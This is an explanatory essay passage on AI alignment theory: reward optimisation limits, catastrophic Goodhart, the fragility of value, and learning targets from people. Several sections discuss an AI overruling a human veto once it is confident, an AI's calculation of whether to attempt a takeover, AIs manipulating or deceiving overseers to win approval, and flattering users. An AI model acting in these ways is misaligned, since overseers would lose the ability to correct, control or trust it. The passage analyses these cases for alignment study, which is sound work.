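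Gao and colleagues had found no equally neat rule for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the best achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

√(the smaller of K and log M)

where K is the allowed drift and M is the number of comparisons. They prove this for a simplified model and tested it with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and scoring models of up to 4 billion. As they raised the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000, the peak gold reward closely followed the predicted curve.

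If the gain is strictly proportional to √log M, 500 times as many comparisons raise it by only about 40 per cent. More feedback also makes stronger optimisation safer, but very slowly, because the drift developers should allow grows only about as fast as log M. Allowing more drift than that risks making the model worse, and allowing less gives up some improvement.

The researchers in both experiments had one advantage over real developers, because they could use the gold reward to see where the peak was. Developers who rely on people's judgements have no gold reward. If their scores come from raters who prefer convincing bluffs, asking those raters when to stop won't reveal that the model has passed its peak.

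### When rare answers get enormous scores

Penalising drift should limit the damage from a faulty reward by keeping the model close to the kind of answers for which the reward was fairly accurate. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this can fail if the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve as the error gets larger. Wealth has heavy tails, with some people having a million times as much as others, while human height has light tails, so nobody is ten times as tall as average.

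Suppose the original model's answer has a 1/x³ chance of getting an undeserved score above x when x is large. A new model writes like the original almost all the time but occasionally gives one of these rare answers with a large undeserved score.

| Undeserved score of the freak answers | How often the original model gives one | How often the new model gives one | Average score gained | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
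| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | 10 | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a billion billion | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 0.0003 |

The new model gains just as much in the second row, but it drifts about 500 times less. It could gain any average score with almost no drift by using ever rarer and more extreme answers, so even a large penalty on drift would not stop it. People would hardly notice a difference, because nearly all its answers would be the same as before.

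This trick fails when the tails are light. Suppose the chance of an undeserved score fell exponentially, by a factor of about 2.7 for each extra point. Giving an answer with an undeserved score of 1,000 once in 100 times would still raise the average by 10, but the drift would be about 10, and using more extreme answers would not reduce it.

Kwa and colleagues use the term "catastrophic Goodhart" for a model that gets an arbitrarily high score while being no more useful than the original. The harm is milder than the name suggests, since the developers lose the benefit of training but need not end up with a worse model. The theorem proves only that such models exist, and Kwa and colleagues think training is more likely to find a model that drifts far from the original and may actually be more useful. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper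 limit, relaxing the penalty on drift can make true value arbitrarily high.

According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), further optimisation stays useful if true value has heavier tails than the error, because the highest scores then mostly belong to options that really are good. As the error's tails become heavier relative to those of true value, optimisation becomes useless and then harmful.

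Kwa and colleagues tested two openly available scoring models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored tens of thousands of random and model-written texts, and also searched for texts with unusually high scores. The results were mostly consistent with light tails. If a model gave the highest-scoring text they found in 1 of every 100 responses, it would drift by more than 13 and its average score would rise by less than 0.03. But they could search only a tiny part of all possible texts, so they couldn't rule out more extreme scores.

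Gao and colleagues saw true value fall under heavy optimisation, which shouldn't happen if errors are light-tailed and independent of true value. Kwa and colleagues think the errors probably depend on true value. For example, suppose a model scores excellent and terrible answers correctly but makes large random errors on mediocre ones. The highest scores will then go to mediocre answers with large positive errors, and stronger optimisation will select those instead of excellent ones, even though the errors have light tails.

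Limiting the reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart, but it can introduce a new error. A trading system whose reward ignored the size of very large losses would have no reason to avoid them. Many programming tasks already have a limit, because an answer either passes the tests or fails. A cheat can then score as much as an honest solution, but no more.

### When the loss stays small

The loss stays small if the target includes everything that matters and gets the weights roughly right. Learning from human writing makes it unlikely that an AI will overlook something as obvious as medicine. Less obvious omissions still happen. For example, OpenAI's thumbs-up ratings did not measure whether advice proved useful later.

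Diminishing returns limit the loss from wrong weights because they lead an AI to spread its resources. Suppose food has a true weight of 1.1, water 0.9 and every other good 1, but the AI swaps the weights of food and water. If value is a weighted sum of the amounts, the AI spends its whole budget on water and achieves only 82 per cent of the best possible value. If value is a weighted sum of their square roots, it spends something on every good and achieves 99 per cent. But diminishing returns don't protect a good that the target omits. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, they help to make the eventual loss certain. Many things people want have diminishing returns, so in real systems diminishing returns probably reduce the harm from misjudged priorities more than the harm from omissions.

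An AI that is unsure of its objective may also avoid the worst mistakes. Suppose value is the product, and the AI thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that medicine matters as much as the other goods and a 90 per cent chance that it doesn't matter at all. It maximises expected value by spending about 1.1 on medicine, which keeps 57 per cent of the true value, compared with none if the AI is certain that medicine doesn't matter. However, uncertainty about the weights of three goods doesn't protect a fourth that the AI has never considered. Most current training produces a single score with no such uncertainty, although an AI could in principle keep learning its objective from people.

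Finally, the loss may stay small if the AI doesn't optimise very hard. Cross and colleagues favour designs such as quantilisers, which Taylor proposed in 2016. A quantiliser picks at random from a top fraction of its options instead of taking the highest-scoring one. A railway with ten switches has 1,024 possible settings. If an AI wrongly rates one disastrous setting above all the others, a maximiser chooses it every time, while a quantiliser that picks from the top 10 per cent chooses it about once in 100. But the quantiliser also often passes over the best setting.

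Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that any AI that pursues a fixed objective defined by outcomes will need limits on its ability. In the situations they consider, nearly all possible outcomes are worth almost nothing to people, and ruling out the bad ones would take an impractical amount of information. An AI that acts at random is still safe in these situations, because it can't achieve much. For example, an AI that manages an energy grid's software would need considerable skill even to get a harmful change accepted. Marklund and colleagues prove that under their conditions a sufficiently capable AI causes a catastrophe, but that limiting its ability to the right degree brings real benefits.

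Real objectives don't stay fixed forever, and people usually get some chance to intervene. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that anyone who predicts a catastrophe from a faulty objective also has to explain how the AI would be in a position to cause it and why safeguards would fail. Marklund and colleagues themselves note that most reward hacking in earlier studies did little harm.

Dragan suggested in 2024 that this was because, although learned rewards were still imperfect, the systems couldn't do anything very consequential and weren't good at optimising their goals in new situations. Both limits have weakened since then. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, which no chatbot from 2022 could have done, however badly its developers had chosen its reward.

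## Whether an almost right target is almost good

As the four-goods example showed, optimising a slightly wrong target can lose almost none of the value or almost all of it. In 2013 Bensinger seemed to take both sides. He called Friendliness "an all-or-nothing target" in his post, but wrote in his comment to Kruel that what an AI is intended for "isn't all-or-nothing", because it can fail in some ways without failing in every way.

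### Two things that could be all-or-nothing

The comment is about which parts of a system work, and the post is about how good the results are. A car with a good engine, good steering and no brakes has most of the properties its makers intended, but driving it down a mountain would still be dangerous. Both statements can therefore be true, and Bensinger's argument depends on both. If a system could only work completely or fail completely, an AI with the wrong target would have no abilities to pursue it with. If results always got worse in proportion to the error, a small error in the target would hardly matter.

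His post refers to a summary of MIRI's position, known as the five theses, which illustrates the point about results with a telephone number. Dialling nine of the ten digits of Yudkowsky's number correctly doesn't connect the caller to someone 90 per cent similar to him. Similarly, according to the summary, getting an AI's goals 90 per cent right doesn't produce 90 per cent of the value. But the summary also compares Friendliness to a threshold that an AI has to reach, which is a weaker claim than "all-or-nothing" suggests. An exam with a pass mark of 70 is all-or-nothing in one sense, but a candidate can pass it with many wrong answers.

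Bensinger conceded in the thread that a merely decent world would still be good, so he can't have meant that anything short of perfection is worthless. The reason he gave in the post was that a half-good AI that edited its own moral drives might not stay half good. This casts doubt on whether a partly right target would last, but leaves open how much good the AI would do in the meantime.

Another commenter asked him whether an AI really had to care "perfectly" about its programmers' intentions. The commenter suggested that people might be able to use an AI fairly safely if it cared approximately and didn't become overwhelmingly powerful at once. The remaining dispute is over how close to right a target must be to pass the threshold and how bad the results are just below it.

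### "Value is Fragile"

In "Value is Fragile", a January 2009 LessWrong essay, Yudkowsky claimed that a future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless it is shaped by something that has inherited human values in detail. The claim applies beyond AI, since people, institutions or friendly aliens could also shape the future.

One simple argument that an almost right target could still be bad is that a world people would like needs energy, materials and space, and most other purposes are better served by using these for something else. An AI that pursues an unrelated purpose will therefore leave little that people value. This argument works well for a target like making paperclips, but it doesn't cover a target that resembles human values and differs in one respect.

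Yudkowsky argued that losing any one of some components of human value, though not all, would make the future worthless. His examples were boredom, contact with reality and consciousness. Without a concern for contact with reality, an AI might put everyone into machines that supply pleasant illusions. Without a concern for consciousness, it might build a busy, flourishing civilisation in which nobody feels anything.

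In the boredom example, an AI that has every human value except boredom repeats a single best experience for ever. Yudkowsky argued that most systems that maximise expected value would search for good options for a while, then keep using the best one they had found. People don't get bored with breathing, but they would tire of even the most exciting day of their lives if it never ended. He imagined an AI that took the stars apart for materials and filled the universe with minds that all had the same experience, one that would have been well worth having once.

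Some readers thought boredom was less special than this. One pointed out that fruit flies and coast guards both search using a pattern of many short moves and occasional long ones, because it is mathematically efficient. Another expected competition to keep the world changing, so that any successful mind would have to keep learning. Both replies show why an AI would explore while it still had something to gain, but not why it would want variety after it had found the best option and had no competitors left.

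A more awkward objection came from someone who wrote that he would count it as a good result if an AI removed his boredom and replayed a peak experience for millions of years. He would call it a catastrophe only in the sense that something even better had been possible. He and Yudkowsky could therefore agree about everything the AI would do and still disagree about how good the result would be.

The size of that disagreement depends on how much a repeated experience is worth. If every repetition is worth as much as the first, a billion repetitions are worth a billion good moments. If each is worth half as much as the one before, the total is

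1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 2

so even an endless series is worth only two good moments. Yudkowsky's conclusion needs something like the second view. Many people probably hold it, but it is a view about value, and no fact about AI could establish it.

Yudkowsky also argued that the loss would be permanent. Human values don't arise in every possible mind, so once the last minds that cared about novelty were gone, no remaining mind would want to bring it back.

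### A wrong digit and a missing entry

Alexey Turchin, who writes about risks to human survival, disagreed with the comparison to a telephone number, where one wrong digit is enough to stop you reaching the right person. He thought human values were more like a phone book, which is still nearly complete after losing one number. Someone who likes fishing, snorkelling and clouds could lose one of these tastes and remain almost the same person. People's tastes do change like this, sometimes overnight.

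Yudkowsky's view falls between the two comparisons, because he remarks that only some losses are fatal. Suppose people have 100 values that contribute equally, but the future is worthless if any of five indispensable ones is missing. If an AI's target omits one value at random, the future has a 95 per cent chance of being 99 per cent as good as it could be and a 5 per cent chance of being worthless. If the target omits ten, the chance of a worthless future rises to 42 per cent, and otherwise the future is 90 per cent as good as it could be. In this example, most single omissions are as mild as Turchin suggests, but a target with several omissions is very dangerous.

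Turchin's comparison has a weakness for powerful AI. The things people value often compete for the same resources, unlike the entries in a phone book. A person who loses interest in fishing leaves the fish alone, but an AI whose target left out fishing might drain the lake to cool a data centre, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model predicts for anything an objective omits. The loss could still be as small as one entry if the worst that could happen to fishing was that nobody did any. But draining every lake would also deprive people of snorkelling and possibly of drinking water.

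### Grace's doubt about fragility

In *But exactly how complex and fragile*, Grace questioned the argument. She thought it rested on a few examples in which a written description left something out entirely, and on the assumption that the AI would quickly take over and keep its values for ever. She doubted that learning systems leave things out in this way. Someone describing a face in writing might forget the nose, to use her example, whereas a machine that has learned from photographs may draw faces that are slightly imperfect but still plainly faces.

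By analogy, an AI that learned its values from people might produce a future they would recognise as a utopia, though not the best one they could have designed after thousands of years of careful thought. If AI gained influence gradually, people could also keep correcting its values, and the outcome would depend on whether they did so faster than its influence grew.

A face generator learns to make images that resemble real photographs, and the comparison with faces is good evidence about that kind of task. An AI that optimises the world would instead look for whatever scores highest on its idea of a good future. A commenter on Grace's essay suggested testing the difference by finding the image that an image classifier rates as most cat-like and seeing whether it looks like a cat. When researchers adjust an image only to make parts of a network respond as strongly as possible, they tend to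 get noise and strange repeating patterns. So a system that recognises ordinary cats well can still give its highest cat rating to an image that looks nothing like a cat.

Another commenter blamed the data. Networks trained only on labelled images get no data from touching objects or moving them and observing the result, so they pick up visual patterns that people ignore. He expected networks trained on richer data to form much the same concept of a tree as people have. He may well be right about trees, but he admitted that he didn't know what the equivalent data for human values would be.

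Part of the trouble is the word "slightly". Two descriptions of a good future may seem nearly identical to a person and be far apart in the way an AI represents the world, or the reverse. One participant sketched a way to make this precise. Close to the best possible world, the value lost by changing two features of it is roughly

loss = ½(a × x² + b × y²)

where x and y are the sizes of the two changes, and a and b measure how sharply value falls in each direction. If a is 0.02 and b is 20, a change of one unit loses 0.01 points in the first direction and 10 points in the second. Both changes are equally small, but one does a thousand times as much harm. The participant warned that this model had many problems. It also says nothing about worlds far from the best one, which are the ones that worried Yudkowsky.

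A reviewer of the essay and its comments thought people were talking past one another because they pictured different scenarios. Someone who imagines engineers giving a fixed formula to a powerful maximiser will call value fragile, while someone who imagines many partly aligned systems, with companies and governments correcting them, will say it isn't. The two may agree about how far the formula is from human values and disagree only about what happens next. On this reading, fragility depends on the whole situation, so the same error could be harmless or disastrous.

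The participants also disagreed about what would count as reassurance. One side wanted to predict whether learned values would turn out well enough. The other side compared this to building the world's longest bridge because earlier, shorter bridges had stood up. An engineer would want to simulate the design first, and nobody knows how to run a comparable check on an AI's values. That is a strong reason for caution, but it doesn't make Grace's prediction false.

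Her prediction depends on training keeping the AI's target close to what people want. A commenter pointed out that this would not hold for a scheming AI, whose real target could be completely different from a human one. Its target would seem almost right but be far off, so evidence about small errors would not apply to it.

### What an AI would do in charge, and whether it would try to take charge

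Carlsmith distinguishes two claims that people often treat as one. The first is that a future controlled by an AI with slightly wrong values would be bad. The second is that such an AI would try to get control. The fragility of value directly supports only the first claim.

Suppose an AI assigns a value of 100 to a future it controls, 0 to a failed attempt at taking control, and h to a future that people control. If its chance of success is p, it expects to gain from trying when

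100 × p > h

If a takeover is almost certain to succeed, an AI has a reason to try even when h is 80, so the argument that it would take over doesn't depend on values being fragile. An AI with exactly the right values might take control too, if it expected to run things better than people would. Fragility then matters only for how people would fare afterwards.

When taking over is difficult, fragility also affects whether the AI would try, because that depends partly on how much the AI values a future run by people (h). If any small difference in values makes the other side's ideal future almost worthless, h might be 5, and the AI would have a reason to act on anything better than a 5 per cent chance of success. If the AI would like most of what people did with the future, h might be 80, and it would need a chance above 80 per cent. In that case, a near miss would be safer than a wide one,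 because the AI would have less to gain from a fight.

People could also raise h on purpose. Carlsmith suggests that they might do this by credibly promising an AI some share of what it wants. This would take few resources if the AI's wants were easy to satisfy. "Make at least one paperclip" looks very much like "make as many paperclips as possible", but people could satisfy the first at once and carry on with their own plans.

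An AI that cared only a little about people might still do a lot for them. If it controlled 100 billion stars and devoted 0.1 per cent of them to what people wanted, people would have 100 million stars. That would be almost no loss to someone whose idea of a good life needs only one planet, but a person who wanted as many happy people as possible would lose 99.9 per cent of what they hoped for. One participant in a debate about whether AIs might be slightly nice observed that humans care a little about the preferences of creatures too weak to bargain with them. He still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 per cent.

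Another suggestion is that an AI might value leaving others in charge of their own affairs. This would make many of its other errors tolerable, because it would not impose them on anyone. But the person who suggested this wasn't sure that the AI would keep this value after thinking its values through, and without it people would lose that protection.

### Whether other people's values would pass

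The general argument for fragility applies Goodhart's law to whole sets of values. Two sets may agree about ordinary choices, but when a very powerful optimiser picks the best option according to one set, that option may be no better according to the other than a random arrangement of matter, which is worth nothing to anybody.

Carlsmith points out that this argument applies to people as well as machines. Some of his friends see nothing wrong with repeating a perfect experience for ever, or with living in a pleasant simulation. By the reasoning of "Value is Fragile", giving one of them control of the future would destroy nearly everything of value, much as a paperclip maximiser would. Classical utilitarians, who want the most happiness, and negative utilitarians, who want the least suffering, have much in common in daily life. But with unlimited power, classical utilitarians might fill the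 universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might empty it. Two classical utilitarians with slightly different ideas of perfect happiness could be just as disappointed with what the other would do.

He borrows an illustration from the blogger Scott Alexander. Several train lines in the San Francisco area share track through the middle of the network, so for most journeys it doesn't matter which train a passenger takes, but the lines end in towns on opposite sides of the map. Moral systems similarly agree that people should give to charity and shouldn't rob the poor, but they disagree when someone follows them to extremes.

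Carlsmith says nobody has yet properly defended the hypothesis that humans would come to agree if they thought for long enough, because they share bodies, genes and upbringings. He calls it a convenient empirical hypothesis. Many people also want good things mainly for themselves and their families, and further thought may not make two selfish people want the same future.

Taken to its limit, the argument would mean that nobody could trust anyone else with the future, or even themselves after reading a book that slightly changed their mind. Yudkowsky doesn't believe this, and neither does Carlsmith, who thinks a great many people would create a far better future than one full of paperclips. So anyone who rejects the conclusion for humans has to say which step fails. Perhaps human values converge, or perhaps small differences in values are less destructive than the argument assumes. In the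 second case, small differences may also be less destructive in an AI whose values are close to human ones, but it would still be unclear whether developers can get an AI's values that close.

People's intuitions about this differ. One LessWrong commenter thought it would be a pretty good outcome if his best friend became superintelligent, though their values weren't identical. A participant in the 2013 thread said he would not reliably want to live under the extreme power of any existing person or institution. He wrote that it might turn out well, but he wouldn't bet on it. These views are compatible, because a future can have a good chance of being fine and still be too risky to choose.

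The test is also unusually severe. Carlsmith notes that to pass it, someone would have to be able to rearrange whole galaxies safely while accepting no input from anyone else. No human ruler has ever had that much power, and people have generally managed their differences by limiting one another's power. He is therefore wary of making this the main test for people or AIs.

### Whether a near miss could be worse than a wide one

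Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, has argued that a near miss could lead to a future much worse than one worth nothing. An AI that maximises paperclips has little use for beings that can feel. It might kill everyone, which would leave few beings to suffer. An AI with an almost right target would still fill the world with people or other minds, because its target is about them. If the target were wrong about how to treat them, the AI could cause suffering on an enormous scale.

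For example, an AI might place great value on keeping people alive and none on sparing them pain. It could keep billions of people alive in misery for as long as its resources lasted. A paperclip maximiser would have no reason to do that. The reversed-reward bug at OpenAI was a very small case of the same kind, because GPT-2's reward encoded in detail what its labellers disliked. A model trained on an unrelated reward would probably have written text that was merely useless.

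Yudkowsky has recommended that designers guard against this by staying far from any AI design in which a small fault could bring about what people most fear. One way is to build an AI for limited tasks and never give it a full description of human values, since a description of everything people want also identifies everything they dread. This advice is hard to follow with language models, which learn what people want and what they dread from human writing before developers train them for any task.

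The argument shows that some near misses could be terrible, but not that most would be. A near miss is terrible only if the error makes the AI create suffering or ignore it, and many errors would only make a good future duller, smaller or more repetitive. Few people would prefer a universe of paperclips to Yudkowsky's universe without boredom.

Whether a target is nearly right also depends on how nearness is measured. Reversing a sign barely changes a program, but it makes the resulting preferences the opposite of the intended ones. A fault that extreme should be easier to notice than a subtle one, and the researchers at OpenAI noticed theirs as soon as they looked at the output. A more worrying near miss would be an AI that treated people well in every situation anyone had tested but badly in some situation that had not yet arisen.

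How bad a near miss seems also depends on a person's values. Carlsmith observes that people who mainly want to prevent suffering can be fairly content with a universe of paperclips or bare rock. They have more reason to fear a near miss than someone who thinks human extinction is about as bad as anything could be.

Whether alignment research is worthwhile depends partly on how much it raises the chance of a terrible future and how bad that future would be. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a good future is worth 100, a universe of paperclips 0 and a future full of suffering −1,000. Research that raises the chance of a good future from 10 to 20 per cent adds 10 points of expected value. If it also raises the chance of the terrible future by one percentage point, that gain is cancelled out. If the terrible future is worth only −100, the research is worthwhile as long as it raises that chance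 by less than ten percentage points.

Nobody has reliable estimates of these probabilities, so the argument is a weak reason to give up on getting the target right. It better supports checking separately for the errors that would do the most harm, such as a reversed sign or a target that includes people's survival but not their pain.

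## Letting the AI work out the target for itself

Many of the difficulties so far arise because people have to specify a target they can't fully describe. An AI clever enough to be dangerous would presumably be good at working out what people want, so its makers might just give it the ideal instruction that programmers call DWIM, short for "do what I mean". Much of Bensinger's 2013 post explains why he thought this would not solve the problem.

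### Three routes to the same target

Bensinger described three ways to make an AI satisfy human preferences. Designers could work out what people want and write it into the program. They could instead work out what a preference is, and program the AI to discover people's preferences and satisfy them. Or they could solve the general problem of meaning, program the AI to follow the real meaning of instructions, and tell it "Satisfy my preferences".

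Suppose the AI will look after a garden. The designers could write the owner's preferences into the program, such as the height of the hedge and the flowers the owner likes. If they solve preference in general, the program instead contains a method for finding out what any owner wants. If they solve meaning in general, it contains a method for interpreting sentences, and the owner says, "Look after the garden the way I'd like."

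Bensinger doubted that solving meaning would be easier than solving values. He thought it might be thousands of separate problems, because brains may store different kinds of ideas in different ways. Language might also be messier than values, since it evolved more recently. An AI would also already need to know most of what being considerate involves to interpret a sentence such as "be considerate to the neighbours". Language models have since weakened these objections by learning to interpret ordinary sentences without anyone having a theory of meaning.

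Two of his other objections hold even if language is easy for an AI to understand. First, an AI that understands an instruction still needs something that makes it act on what the speaker meant. Second, "do what you're told" leaves a lot unspecified. If the garden's owner says "get rid of the moles", an AI that cares only about carrying out commands could poison the whole lawn.

His main objection is that designers have to give a seed AI its target before it understands much. Suppose they tell it to replace its values with Friendly ones as soon as it is clever enough to know what "Friendly" means. The seed can't interpret the word yet, so they have to give it a test for recognising Friendly values, such as whether people approve of them in a survey. Years later the AI may understand exactly what its designers meant, but its code still refers to the survey. If the test is slightly wrong, the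 AI will adopt whatever values pass it.

Bensinger concluded that anyone who could code an AI to care reliably about its programmers' true intentions would already have solved Friendliness. This is fair, but letting the AI work out the target may still be useful, because making it care about one thing, what its makers intend, might be much easier than writing down everything they want.

A commenter proposed a different shortcut, which was to confine an AI, ask it to design a Friendly one, and check the design before building it. Another replied that an AI able to design a Friendly AI could also predict how people would react to each design, and could offer the one that served its own goals. Some answers are easy to check. For example, anyone can multiply two numbers to see whether they are factors of a third. But to check a design for Friendliness, people would need to know what makes a design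 Friendly, which is what they were asking the AI to tell them.

### Loosemore's 2014 paper

An AI with the wrong target might also notice the mistake and correct it by itself. In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Loosemore (2014) argued that this was the most likely outcome. The title refers to a hypothetical AI that puts everyone on a dopamine drip because its makers told it to make people happy.

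Loosemore begins with a safeguard that Yudkowsky had also recommended, extra code that compares the AI's goals with what the programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky had warned that an AI that prefers satisfied programmers might rewire their brains, because this would satisfy them more than any change to its code. Loosemore asks why an AI that is supposed to check with its programmers before acting would rewire their brains without asking. He suspects the answer is that rewiring would be more efficient, and doubts that efficiency would excuse an AI from all its other rules.

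Both of them could be right, depending on how the check works. Suppose the drip scores 100 on the AI's main goal and improving people's lives in ordinary ways scores 40. If the programmers' disapproval only takes off 30 points, the drip still wins, 70 to 40. If the AI needs their approval for every plan, they can reject the drip, and the AI would also have to ask before rewiring their brains. Such a rule would have to cover everything the AI does, including how it describes its plans. Otherwise it could get approval for the drip by calling it a vitamin programme.

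Loosemore's central argument rests on an AI knowing its own limits. It would know that its abstract concepts are imprecise, that its probabilities may be wrong, that it sometimes has to cut a search short, and that updates to its reasoning may have unexpected effects. Suppose its programmers say that a design error is making it act against their intentions, and that the dopamine drip is the result. In the usual stories, the AI carries on. Loosemore thinks it could do this only if its designers had made it treat its own conclusions as beyond question, which he calls the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. An AI that followed this doctrine while knowing that it makes mistakes would contain a contradiction.

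Loosemore blames the stories on an assumption that AI will reason with explicit statements and choose the action with the highest expected score. He prefers a design in which many simple elements adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as possible. The goals of such a system depend on a lot of context, so one badly written statement couldn't determine the system's behaviour by itself. Loosemore points out that nobody has built a general intelligence of the logical kind, while about seven billion people are examples of the other kind. He expects even a badly designed logical AI to notice its contradiction, rebuild itself using the design he prefers, and make the checking code as secure as it can.

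### Noticing a conflict and resolving it

The main reply is that noticing a conflict between its goal and its makers' wishes doesn't determine which the AI will follow. The AI's goal of raising dopamine isn't a claim about the world, so evidence about its makers' wishes can't refute it. Similarly, a woman may know that her parents wanted her to be a doctor and still become a musician, without being confused about anything.

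A participant in a discussion of the paper compared two versions of the nanny. One aims to make people's brain chemistry match a recorded example. It will take advice about chemistry, but arguments about true happiness are irrelevant to its goal. The other aims to do whatever its programmers say will make people happy. If they convince it that it has misunderstood them, it will change its plans. But nobody can persuade it to listen to the rest of humanity instead, because its goal refers only to the programmers. An AI could also have a procedure for revising its goals, but its designers would then have to get that procedure right.

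Loosemore's argument therefore works for an AI that already treats its goals as guesses about what its makers intended. Such an AI would see a mismatch between its goals and that intention as a fault to correct, just as a courier who finds the wrong address on a parcel looks up the right one. The argument doesn't show that every intelligent system would treat its goals this way.

In the discussion, Loosemore pointed out that any AI revises its intermediate goals. If it builds parks to make people happy and the parks don't help, it will stop building them. He suggested making friendliness an intermediate goal too, so that evidence could correct it. Someone asked what higher goal it would serve. Loosemore first suggested a long and deliberately vague statement that warned against extremes, then said it would be simpler to have no supreme goal and rely on a large number of constraints.

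This is closer to how language models work than the explicit formula he was attacking, and it deserves more credit than it got at the time. But spreading a target across a network doesn't make it the right one. No single line of code made GPT-4o flatter people, but it still flattered them until OpenAI intervened.

The best defence of Loosemore came from a commenter on Bensinger's post who didn't rely on the claim about infallibility. The commenter proposed an AI with two goals, to understand English and to obey the instruction "be friendly to humans". Developers would have to get the AI to understand language anyway, because an AI that nobody can talk to is of limited use and can't be told to stop. The AI would work out the details of friendliness as its English improved, and people could test its understanding along the way. The commenter accepted that somebody would have to program the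 AI to care about the instruction, but didn't think this objection was fatal. Children aren't born with a list of what makes other people happy, and they learn a lot from smiles and words of approval.

Bensinger replied that a powerful AI could produce smiles and approving words in ways no one wanted. He also denied that a general AI needs to be able to pass for human, since intelligent aliens probably couldn't. He thought a seed AI might be good at programming long before it was good at conversation, in which case its makers would have to set its target without relying on its understanding of language. This prediction was wrong for the systems people have built, which could hold a conversation years before they could do much AI research. But the commenter's plan still needs an AI that obeys the instruction for its own sake, which fluent English doesn't guarantee.

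### Learning the target by watching people

Researchers have also tried to state the shortcut mathematically. In inverse reinforcement learning, a system watches someone act and works out which reward would explain their behaviour. A robot that adopted that reward as its own might watch someone drink coffee and then try to get coffee for itself. In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and colleagues proposed a version called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which the robot tries to satisfy the person's preferences without knowing at first what they are.

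They describe it as a game with two players, a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, which depends on the state of the world, on what each of them does, and on a number or set of numbers called θ (theta) that describes the human's preferences. Only the human knows θ. The robot starts with a probability for each possible value and updates these probabilities as it watches the human act. Each player tries to maximise the expected total of

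reward(state, human's action, robot's action; θ)

In an example adapted from "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning", a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ to the human and each staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot starts out treating every value of θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The human goes first and makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. After seeing this choice, the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

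Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples. If she considers only her own turn, she makes two staples, because they are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth only 1. A robot that expects her to act this way infers that θ is somewhere below 0.5, with an average of 0.25, so it makes 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 to her. But if both players know they are cooperating, she makes one of each to show that she has no strong preference. The robot then makes 50 of each, which are worth 50 to her.

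| Human makes | Robot makes | Total value when θ = 0.49 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 90 staples | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 50 of each | 51.00 |

She gives up 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's. The human's best strategy therefore includes teaching the robot, and a robot that only copies an expert doing her own work may learn less than it could.

The robot's uncertainty also gives it a reason to accept correction and leave the human in charge of its off switch. Suppose it thinks a plan has a 70 per cent chance of being worth 10 to her and a 30 per cent chance of being worth −20. Going ahead is worth 1 on average. If it lets her veto the plan, and she always blocks bad plans and allows good ones, the average rises to 7.

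That reason weakens as the robot becomes more confident. Suppose it is 99.9 per cent sure the plan is good, and expects her to veto one good plan in 100 by mistake. Going ahead is worth 9.97 on average and asking her about 9.89, so the robot overrules her. This would be fine if its confidence were justified. But if the true θ isn't among the values it considers possible, it may become very sure of a wrong one. Yudkowsky calls this the problem of fully updated deference, because an AI that thinks it has nothing left to learn from people has no reason to defer to them.

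The robot's makers have therefore still specified a target, "whatever θ turns out to be", along with the possible values of θ and a theory of how human behaviour reveals it. This may well be easier than writing down the preferences, but an error in the theory can still give the robot the wrong target.

### Telling preferences from mistakes

In the paperclip game, the robot can learn from the human because it assumes she chooses well. But real people forget things, give in to temptation and misjudge risks. In 2018, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that an AI can't use behaviour alone to separate what people want from the mistakes they make in pursuing it.

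One way to model behaviour is as the result of a reward, which represents what someone wants, and a planner, which represents how they turn their wants into actions. An observer sees only the behaviour. Suppose Sam has cake for lunch every day although the canteen also serves salad. Several pairs of planner and reward explain this equally well.

| How Sam chooses | What Sam wants | What Sam eats |
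|---|---|---|
| Picks what he wants most | Cake | Cake |
| Gives in to whatever smells best | Salad | Cake |
| Always picks what he wants least | Salad | Cake |
| Follows a fixed habit | Nothing in particular | Cake |

An AI that accepts the first explanation will bring Sam more cake, while one that accepts the second will help him resist it. Watching him for another year won't settle the question, and neither will asking him, because his answer is also behaviour that needs explaining. If he says he wishes he ate less cake, he may mean it, or he may say it because his colleagues would approve. To tell which, the AI needs some assumption about when people's words reveal what they want.

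Armstrong and Mindermann showed that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do with this kind of problem, isn't enough here. Suppose a complete description of everything Sam would do takes a million bits. The claim that he wants exactly what he does and chooses perfectly might add only 100 bits. The true explanation has to predict the same behaviour and also identify which of his choices are mistakes, so it is unlikely to be shorter. The strange explanation that he always does the opposite of what he wants is about as simple as the one that he never makes a mistake.

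They concluded that an AI needs what they call normative assumptions, which it can't get from observation alone. For example, it might assume that regret usually means someone made a mistake. People make such assumptions about one another all the time and mostly agree on them, so they hardly notice. An AI may still be able to learn human preferences, but only if somebody or something supplies the assumptions. Human writing is full of them, so a model that has read thousands of accounts of people breaking their diets will probably guess correctly about Sam. It is much less certain to guess correctly about cases that people disagree on or have never written about.

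### What language models changed

In 2007 Yudkowsky described a machine that grants wishes by changing the probabilities of events. In his example, a man whose mother is trapped in a burning building wishes for her to be far from its centre, and an explosion throws her out. The man wanted her alive and unhurt, but he specified only her distance from the centre. By 2023, GPT-4 could easily have explained what was wrong with that outcome.

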